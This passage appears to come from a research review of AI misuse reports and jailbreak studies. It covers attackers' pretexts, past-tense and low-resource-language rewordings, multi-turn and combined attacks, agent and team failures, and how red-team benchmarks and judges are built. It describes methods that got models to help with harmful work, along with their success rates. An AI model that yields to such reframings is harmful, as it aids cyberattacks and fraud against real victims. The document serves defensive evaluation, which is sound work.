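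Guru and colleagues gave their maximum risk score, 100, to a group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group stood out because its software let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users, and neither the number nor the type of techniques distinguished the most dangerous users overall. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers say better detection may explain part of the rise.

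Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) similarly reports that attackers most commonly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. Some pose as security experts. Others automate their requests. One North Korean group, for example, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked.

More recent reports describe attacks in which people write fewer of the prompts themselves. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a Google finding that AI agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers an attack that Google reported in November 2026. The tools succeeded on their own but left conspicuous traces, which may have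 made this attack easier to discover.

### Misuse outside hacking

Most of the detailed cases concern cybercrime. The Cisco study relied largely on coding tools, so it was unlikely to find much else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is broader, covering activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a sample of typical misuse.

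One of these cases involved a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Its operator used Claude to write job descriptions, employment contracts and a scoring system for staff articles. When Claude flagged the scoring as politically weighted, the operator kept the system but gave it a neutral label. After Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. Much of this was office work that a reader without the surrounding evidence might have taken for a radio station's routine business.

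OpenAI found something similar in a Russian operation aimed at Latin America, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they did produce some, including fake leaked documents.

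Other operations asked for the deceptive content itself. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably in China, that generated social media comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Any single such comment is an opinion many real people hold, and the deception lies in who posts it and how many times. In August OpenAI also banned accounts linked to romance and investment fraud in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

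These cases suggest that the problem of ordinary-looking requests extends beyond hacking. They are much weaker evidence about dangers such as biological weapons. Far fewer people have a professional reason to ask for the most harmful details in that field, so a pretext that works for a server test might fail.

### What developers do not see

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information, so accounts that the detection tools miss may never appear in its reports. The investigation of the radio station began with a tip from an outside group, which shows that the company finds some serious misuse only because someone notices its effects elsewhere.

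Attackers also hide behind other people's accounts. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use a model. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Google has found underground services that claim to run their own models but pass requests to jailbroken commercial ones. In both cases the account does not belong to the person making the request, which limits what the developer can learn from its history.

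The organisations behind these reports also have commercial interests. Cisco sells security products, and its researchers advised companies to build their own protections rather than trust those of the models. Google sells security services as well as AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to show that they catch abuse. Because these interests differ, agreement between the reports is notable. Cisco says that safeguards did little and Google says that it is improving them, yet both describe attackers who posed as security professionals and got help.

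### Jailbreaks and conversations collected in the wild

Researchers have also gathered prompts from the public. In *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks that appeared between December 2022 and December 2023 on sites such as Reddit and Discord and in open datasets. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. *WildChat* (2024) contains another million, from April 2023 to May 2024, with users who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their conversations collected.

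The jailbreak collection is closer to real use than attacks invented in a laboratory, but people share prompts online when they are clever or reusable, and few would bother to post something as plain as a claim to own a server. The two conversation collections may well include harmful requests that look ordinary, but nobody can identify them without knowing what the user did next. A serious criminal also had good reason to avoid a service that openly recorded conversations for research.

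All three collections predate the widespread use of coding agents, which most of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study used. Prompts from 2023 are a useful record of how people attacked chatbots, but they contain little that resembles a project spread over dozens of sessions, with instructions in files and access to a command line.

### Ordinary requests and the distributional gap

Research on jailbreaks usually starts with a plainly harmful request, such as one of the 32 that Wei and colleagues used, and changes its form until the model answers. This method leaves out requests that a model would grant anyway. If someone asks for help testing "my own server", there is no refusal to overcome, and a judge who reads only the text would have no reason to mark the answer as harmful. Such requests are therefore largely absent from attack datasets, even though they are common in records of misuse.

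They are still familiar to the model, however. Developers train models on large amounts of programming, security work and office writing, and reward them for helping. A malicious request that looks like this work may resemble very few of the examples of harm and a great many of the examples of legitimate use. The model has therefore learned to help with such requests.

Many recorded failures occurred on inputs close to the centre of the training data, whereas the distributional-gap argument predicts failures far from it. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the divergence between familiar and malicious requests may be small while λ, the error that even the best classifier would make, is large. The argument's practical conclusion still holds, since a high score on a set of strange prompts is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a plausible lie. But training on a wider range of attacks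 would do little about malicious requests worded like legitimate ones, as in the server example.

A coverage gap does appear at the level of whole operations. Hephaestus gave each agent a narrow task, so that no single agent's work looked like a complete attack. A classifier trained on single requests may have been trained on similar ones, but it would have had no examples of how they were combined. More varied training data could help if the examples were complete projects and the classifier had access to activity across sessions.

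Automated attacks make this more pressing. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose lead agent divided reconnaissance and other work among many subagents. In such a system, a model writes most of the requests, probably in much the same style that legitimate coding agents use to instruct one another. None of these reports measures how similar the malicious and legitimate requests are, although developers have the data to find out.

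### How the safeguards shape the attacks

Attackers have little reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025), Google's head of threat intelligence describes a user who asked Gemini to find flaws in a compromised system. When the model declined, the user claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, received useful help, and kept using the same story for several weeks. Google closed the user's accounts and says it used the case to strengthen both the model and its classifiers.

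Nine months later, Cisco's researchers reported that the same pretext still worked. This suggests that closing one account and retraining one company's model had not made the pretext useless in general. It does not prove that Google's changes failed, because the researchers do not say when the conversations took place or which models accepted the pretext.

If plain claims of permission stopped working, some attackers would probably turn to the encodings and elaborate prompts that researchers study, so their absence from today's logs is a poor reason to stop testing for them. Other attackers would leave, as the person who was attacking Telegram apps did. Developers count that as a success, but the victims may be no better off.

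Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models involved in its cases. The safeguards may have stopped attackers, attackers may have chosen easier models without trying these two, or some may have succeeded unnoticed. More logs from attackers' own machines could help distinguish these explanations, because they would include failed attempts and show which model the attacker tried next.

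## Refusal training on rewordings, other languages and agent tasks

An attacker whose request is refused can ask again in a different way. Researchers therefore take harmful requests that a model refuses, change the wording, tense or language, and check whether the model still refuses. The subject stays roughly the same, so a model that had learned to refuse the subject should refuse the new versions too. Other studies change the model's situation instead, by giving it tools or making it part of a team.

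### Related questions and paraphrases

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) started with the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of misuse. For each request, they used language models to write about 1,000 related questions in natural language, without telling the models to look for jailbreaks. They also collected about 1,000 simple paraphrases of each request for comparison.

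GPT-4o gave no harmful answers when asked each of the 100 original requests once. When asked each one 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to only 3 of them. But at least one related question produced a harmful answer for 89 of the requests, and at least one paraphrase did so for 67.

Those figures describe an attacker willing to try 1,000 times. On average, a single related question had about a 3.6% chance of success, and a single paraphrase about 2.2%. Grading mistakes also add up over 1,000 tries. If the model that graded the answers mislabelled just 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful, it would add about five false successes per request. But 11 requests had no recorded success among their related questions, which suggests that the error rate was lower, at least on some subjects.

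The results for older and newer models differed in an interesting way:

| Model | Original requests that produced a harmful answer | Harmful answers per 1,000 related questions | Harmful answers per 1,000 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 100 | 36 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 of 100 | 45 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29 of 100 | 123 | 264 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 of 100 | 95 | 357 |

GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B failed most often on paraphrases, which stay closest to the original requests. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were much safer overall, but failed more often on related questions than on paraphrases. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models had trained on the JailbreakBench requests. If so, the training protected best against those exact requests, less well against paraphrases, and least well against related questions, which approached the subject from another direction. A distributional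 gap would produce this pattern, but the developers have not published their safety training data, so the explanation remains a guess.

In a stricter test on GPT-4, the researchers counted a question as successful only if it produced a harmful answer in at least three of four tries. Related questions still succeeded for 82% of requests, and paraphrases for 41%. The difference was largest for physical harm, where paraphrases worked for one of the ten requests and related questions for all ten.

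### The past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) made a smaller change by turning requests from the same test set into questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced a harmful answer. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

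| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Repeated tries explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense version succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The rates also depend on the judge, which was GPT-4 for the figures above. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the past-tense success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

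The judges may have disagreed partly about what counts as harm. People have good reasons to ask about past crimes, and a historical answer may be of little practical use. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, tended to give less specific answers than the other models, so its 78% probably overstates the danger. Its reasoning sometimes included the possibility that a request was harmful, but it answered anyway because the question was historical.

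The researchers offer two explanations for why the past tense worked better than the future tense. Safety datasets may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Only the first explanation describes a gap in coverage. Adding more unusual inputs to the training data would not obviously correct the second problem, because it is a mistaken judgement about a familiar kind of question.

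Training directly on the past tense helped. The researchers turned 50 of the requests into 394 past-tense examples with refusals, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on them, and tested it on the other 50 requests. When these examples made up 2% of the training mix, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 74% to 24%, while over-refusal on harmless requests about similar topics rose from 3% to 6%. At 5% of the mix, the success rate was zero but over-refusal reached 22%. The new training generalized easily to past-tense requests on other subjects, even though the model's earlier refusal training had not generalized to the past tense. The researchers did not test whether the extra training also helped against other unfamiliar wordings.

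Some leading models still had this weakness a year later. OpenAI (2025), in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, using 60 prohibited questions in about 20 variations each. The Claude models were generally robust but did worst on past-tense questions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted these better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before answering, failed on them much more consistently.

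Two problems complicate these observations. First, OpenAI's automatic grader made many mistakes, especially when a model redirected a request instead of refusing bluntly. After reading many of the answers, staff concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the apparent difference between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. Second, the published failures vary in seriousness. One is a general account of how racism spread in the past, which could appear in a history textbook. Another, from o4-mini, gives detailed advice on deceiving health inspectors.

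It is also unclear why o3 did better. It may have been better at recognising intent, or OpenAI may have trained it on past-tense examples, since the 2024 paper had made the weakness public. Testing with a known attack cannot distinguish these explanations.

*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found the same weakness in three image generators. The success rates in its abstract (67% to 100%) are higher than those in its results table (about 62% on average).

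Rewording more generally remains one of the better ways to attack current models with a single prompt. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent 2,006 attack prompts to each of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Mild paraphrase was among the three most effective techniques. But single prompts rarely succeeded against the strongest models, with overall attack success rates of 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% for GPT-5.4. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products.

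### Other languages

Translation is a natural test of mismatched generalization because safety data are mostly in English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, gave them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. Four of the languages were low-resource, meaning that little training text is available in them.

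| Language | Harmful help | Refusal | Unclear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

79% of the requests succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The figure was 22% for four languages with more data, such as Thai and Ukrainian, and 11% for four with the most, such as Arabic and Italian. Refusals had evidently spread well beyond English, but much less reliably to languages with little training text.

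A low attack success rate did not always mean that GPT-4 was safe. In Guarani, it gave harmful help with 16% of requests but refused only 18%. Most of its other answers were unclear. Sometimes it misunderstood the request, produced nonsense or translated the text into English. A more capable model might understand the same request and answer it, much as GPT-4 answered encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read.

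In 2025, OpenAI similarly found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted some requests in low-resource languages such as Guarani, apparently because they did not understand the requests. This protection could disappear as models learn more languages. Translation in general had become a less effective attack on the Claude models, while o3 still failed on a few requests in low-resource languages.

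Two studies from 2026 suggest that a gap remains. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Human annotators made the final decision on which answers were acceptable. The difference varied with the type of harm. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations.

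*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a larger problem and looks for its cause inside the models. The researchers measured responses to harmful and harmless requests separately, because a model that struggled with a language might simply follow instructions badly. In lower-resource languages, models often still answered harmless requests normally but refused fewer harmful ones.

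They also found that the models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, including in some cases where the models seldom refused. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal in Qwen2.5-7B, using a direction they had identified in high-resource languages, the model refused more often. They had to strengthen the signal more for lower-resource languages.

The model had some internal signal that the translated requests were harmful, as it did in the persona jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues studied, but the signal was weaker and often did not lead to a refusal. If the same is true of larger models, developers may need to strengthen the connection between detecting harm and refusing, rather than teach the concept of harm again in every language.

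For widely used languages, newer results are more encouraging but vary between models. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, divided each harmful request into two parts and wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine combinations. GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the 190 requests in every combination. For Mistral Small 4, the refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 18.9) depending on which part was in Spanish. The difference was 12.1 points when a second judge model labelled the responses.

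Gemini 2.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model showed smaller differences, mostly around 5 points, which did not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A test that translates whole requests would miss such effects. The automatic checks on translated prompts removed 14 of the 17 requests about chemical and biological harm that had reached that stage, so the results are of little use for judging those dangers. They also do not cover languages like Zulu or Guarani, where the older failures were worst.

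### Several techniques at once

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that attacks on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeded 14.3% of the time with one technique and 71.4% of the time with three combined. The researchers prepared 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm.

Those rates are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper also presents them as one successful category out of seven and five out of seven, so the effective sample may be seven categories rather than 70 prompts. If the categories count as seven independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the combined attack's success rate is about 29% to 96%.

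The paper also gives a separate result for only one of the three techniques, so readers cannot check whether the model resisted the other two. One pair of techniques reached 71.4%, while the other pairs reached 28.6% and 42.9%. Adding a technique did not always help. The researchers suggest that the combined tasks left the model with too little capacity to reason about safety, but they did not test that explanation against others.

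OpenAI's 2025 exercise provides some independent support. The company's reasoning models usually resisted distracting instructions and encodings, but o3 failed on some prompts that combined several of them.

Complicated inputs can also make a model's answers worse, though the loss can be small. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) found that 28 jailbreaks lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort by only 7.7%. A preliminary agent test showed a larger loss of 40%.

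### From chat to tools

If a chat model explains how to do something harmful, the user still has to do it. A model with tools can do some of the work itself, so a failure to refuse may have more serious results. Refusing correctly is also harder, because the harm may become apparent only after many steps, and much of what the model reads is files, web pages and program output rather than questions from a user.

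AgentHarm, a benchmark published in 2024, tests whether models with tools will carry out harmful tasks. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, GPT-4o mini refused 1% to 22% of the time and scored 62% to 82% on a measure of how much of the harmful work it completed.

The same model looked much safer in chat, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it gave harmful answers to just 1% of direct requests, as judged by GPT-4. The contrast suggests that refusals transferred poorly from chat to tool use, but the two tests used different requests and grading. A fairer comparison would give one model the same harmful goals with and without tools.

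*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* also reports a "vulnerability rate" of 98.8% for harmful tool calls that the researchers placed within otherwise legitimate tasks. The paper does not state the number of trials. It attributes the result to models checking later actions less carefully once they have treated a task as legitimate. It also suggests that an agent's strong focus on finishing the task weakens its judgement about safety. This resembles the problem of competing objectives, since training that makes an agent persistent can also make it less willing to stop.

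The camera case in the attackers' logs is consistent with this explanation, but the user had also lied about the purpose of the work, so the logs cannot show how much of the failure came from tool use and how much from the lie.

### Teams of agents

Many developers now divide work among several agents that run on the same model. Each agent may behave as its training intended while the team produces a result that a single agent would have avoided. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) measured this effect in five Claude models. The study tested how agents balanced safety against business goals, not whether they refused malicious requests.

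In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient on average, even if the program treated no one unnecessarily.

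The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of one manager and eight programmers. They ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender, and attracting views conflicted with avoiding misinformation. The safety score for this task was the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

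| Model | Change in sepsis score, team against single agent | Change in news score, team against single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −12 to −17 points |

Greater capability did not reliably shrink the gap. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted either team result from how the model behaved on its own, or from the other team result.

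Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. To test this, they had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. This supports their explanation, although the statistics alone cannot prove what caused the gap. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

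Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Adding a group chat also had mixed results. The most reliable change was having the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and give one agent the authority to fix any safety problem. The models could evidently behave more safely when their roles made them responsible for the overall result.

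The team results only partly fit the argument about narrow training examples. Developers may have trained these models on too few examples of teamwork, but they also trained them to stay within their assigned tasks. That is usually sensible, because an agent that freely changed other agents' work could cause other harm. Even with more examples of harmful requests, developers would still have to decide when an agent should go beyond its instructions.

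A third set of tasks was closer to an ordinary refusal test. Teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with ethically doubtful projects such as evading sanctions or manipulating opinion before an election. A model graded the proposals for compliance with ethical principles. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse than a single agent. Claude Opus 4.7 showed some differences between teams and single agents, and the other models showed smaller gaps.

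The study helps explain why the agents in the Hephaestus operation, each with a small part of the attack, rarely or never objected. It does not measure how easily criminals can exploit teams of agents, because every agent was cooperative and no attacker took part in these tests. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite work by Jones and colleagues showing that attackers can combine individually safe models to complete tasks that neither model completes reliably alone.

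### Improvements and remaining weaknesses

Newer models are clearly better at refusing direct requests and many familiar ways of disguising them. The Claude models in OpenAI's exercise largely resisted older role-play attacks and simple style or format changes. GPT-5.4-mini's refusals held steady across mixtures of English, Chinese and Spanish. Some of this progress may be general, and some may come from training on published attacks. Most of these studies retest known techniques, so they cannot distinguish the two.

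Reasoning before answering seems to help, though not always. Conley and Chang found that turning on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points. But o1-preview's reasoning often led it to answer past-tense requests. In another of OpenAI's tests, where users tried to persuade a model acting as a maths tutor to give away answers, Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Claude Opus 4 with it.

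Longer conversations remain a problem for nearly all the models that Conley and Chang tested. In these attacks, the attacker could respond to a refusal, reframe the request or approach the goal gradually:

| Model | Success rate, single prompt | Success rate, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

By contrast, attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often over several turns than on single prompts. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so conversation length may not be the only reason each model's score changed. But the models' ranking also changed, so a buyer who compared only single-prompt scores could choose the wrong model for a chatbot.

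There is the least evidence for the settings where earlier failures were most severe. None of these wording and language tests included Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and the 2026 study that examined low-resource languages most closely drew much of its detail from a 7-billion-parameter model. The most recent agent experiment covers only Claude models and mostly measures trade-offs between goals. Developers could fill much of this gap by testing their newest models on the same set of harmful goals in several languages, over long conversations, and with and without tools.

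## Red-team suites and benchmarks

A red-team suite is a collection of attacks that an evaluator can run on different models. Its builders choose a set of harmful requests, apply known attacks to them, and pick a judge to decide which attacks worked. The result is usually a single attack success rate, which makes models easy to compare. But the rate depends on the builders' choices as well as the model, and some of those choices can change it greatly.

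### How a suite is built

The starting point is a seed request, which asks plainly for something harmful. An attack template is a reusable way to disguise or reframe a request. Applying a few dozen templates to a few hundred seeds can produce thousands of jailbreaks.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail a suite from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. The team ran about 12,000 prompts from an existing safety test on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. In each of 11 hazard categories, such as violent crime and hate, they then kept the 75 prompts that the most models had answered safely. From each 75, two people picked 24 that were short, direct and easy to transform, leaving 264 seed prompts.

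This is a reasonable way to measure the effect of jailbreaks, since an attack can't break a safeguard that has already failed. It also favours requests with an obvious harmful purpose, whereas many users in the Cisco logs stated an innocent one.

The team took 12 known attack techniques from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and tuned each one on a few development models. They keep the attack prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. A group of language models gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it counts as unsafe.

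A low attack success rate on a suite like this means that the model resisted most of these prompts, within the number of tries allowed and by this judge's definition of success. A developer who runs the same suite on every version of a model can notice when new training has damaged a safeguard.

But the refusal rate can't be used to tell why the model refused. The model may have recognised the harm, a familiar template or a single alarming word, or it may have misunderstood the request. An attacker could get around a refusal that depends on a word much more easily than one that depends on the harm. A genuine success is more informative than a refusal because it proves that a weakness exists. Refusals leave open whether other kinds of prompt would work. Even if the model refuses every prompt in a test, similar prompts might still succeed, and a smaller test leaves more of this risk.

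### How reliable the judges are

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from the public AdvBench dataset. One judge counted an answer as a successful attack if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Another, a language model, checked for a refusal and rated how specific and convincing the answer was.

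Translating the requests into low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase list, the highest rate of the eight attacks, but only 2.7% according to the language model, the lowest. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. Yong and colleagues had avoided this problem in their 2023 study of GPT-4 by counting unclear answers separately.

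Better judges can closely match human labels. Mu tested six judges on the same human-labelled answers. The best was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. On one dataset of 400 answers, it matched the human labels 92.3% of the time and misclassified 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. The JailbreakBench judge did worse. On a second dataset, with no outright refusals, its accuracy was 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the answers it classified as successes were actual successes.

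*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers attacked four open models, used an automatic judge to pick out answers that seemed harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then gave four other judges a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers from this collection, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. One of them, the judge released with HarmBench, another public suite, had agreed with people on 88.3% of answers in Mu's first dataset. Here, its accuracy on answers to undisguised requests was 45% for one attacked model and 58% for another.

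The difference probably comes mostly from the mix of answers. Mu's first dataset included plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The second study left out every answer that the first judge had called safe, so its near-chance accuracy applies only to answers that a machine had already flagged as harmful. Those answers still matter a great deal for attack success rates, because every reported success is an answer that some judge has flagged.

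Judges also have a distributional gap, because their developers check them on one mix of answers and researchers then use them on another, with new models and stranger attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that judges agreed only moderately with each other and differed on many individual answers. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with human labels and found both false alarms and missed harmful answers. Llama Guard, a guard classifier, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini raised far fewer false alarms but agreed less with the human labels overall.

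False alarms inflate an attack's success rate most when it generates many answers to each request, because one mistake by the judge is enough for the attack to count as successful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on thousands of tries had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because for some requests nearly all of them were wrong. It helped more to require several flagged answers to a request before counting the attack as a success.

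### Duplicates and alarming words in the seed requests

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench and HarmBench. Researchers have built several other suites partly from these two, and more than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench, or their main derivatives, so their flaws spread widely.

The audit first measured how similar the requests in each dataset were to one another, with a score of 1 meaning identical. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to another at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school maths problems. HarmBench was more varied, with 16% duplicates at the same threshold.

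Duplicates make a test look larger than it is. If 20 of 100 requests ask for the same thing in almost the same words, a model gets 20 points for learning to refuse that one thing. Golchin and Wetter removed duplicates from AdvBench at a threshold of 0.9 and had 207 requests left.

They also found that both datasets were full of overtly alarming words, such as "steal" and "without getting caught", which people planning a crime have little reason to use. To find out how much these words mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request without them while trying to keep its aim and details. They then gave both versions to ten models. The table shows the attack success rates for four of the models and the average for all ten.

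| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93% | 82.61% | 11.00% | 78.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.42% | 79.71% | 8.50% | 70.50% |
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 81.18% | 0.50% | 89.00% |
| Grok 4 | 17.87% | 90.82% | 36.00% | 80.00% |
| Average of ten | 3.86% | 87.54% | 10.55% | 79.10% |

On a third dataset, which was not used to design the rewriting, the average rose just as sharply, from 3.54% to 88.06%. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models refused mainly because of the alarming words, and that the datasets therefore overestimate safety.

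The rewriting may have changed the request. If the new version asked for something milder, a helpful answer might have been correct. To guard against this, the researchers graded each answer against the aim of the original request and counted it only if it was both harmful and of practical use. But the rewriting changed more than individual words, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from vocabulary alone. Results from Addepalli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary was not the only cause. When they asked GPT-4o ordinary questions on related subjects, not written as attacks, it gave harmful answers only 3.6% of the time.

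The choice of judge is another weakness. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and graded the answers, so if it misclassified a rewritten request as keeping its original aim, it could repeat the error when grading. It also rated nearly all the harmful answers as practical (98% to 100% on average), so either the answers were useful or the check was too lenient to remove much. The paper includes a comparison with human ratings, but other studies of judges show that agreement on one set of answers may not carry over to another.

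Judge error alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. If only 22% of the reported successes were real, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the AdvBench figure would fall from 87.54% to about 19%, still several times the original 3.86%. This correction is harsh because many of the false successes in that study came from attacks with thousands of tries, whereas the table's figures come from a single rewritten version of each request. The models were clearly less safe than their original scores suggested, but how much less is uncertain.

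Golchin and Wetter also infer that developers' private tests rely on the same alarming words, because the rewritten requests worked on models whose developers had called them reasonably safe. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they did not examine those tests. Both work at Labelbox, a data-labelling company that stands to gain from demand for better datasets. None of the ten models is among the strongest available now.

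### What the MLCommons benchmark found

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on their suite's 264 plain requests, then on the same requests in disguised form. The results cover eleven of the twelve attacks, because the judge could not handle the twelfth. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% on the disguised ones. The difference, 7.57 percentage points, is the "resilience gap".

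| Hazard category | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, under attack | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

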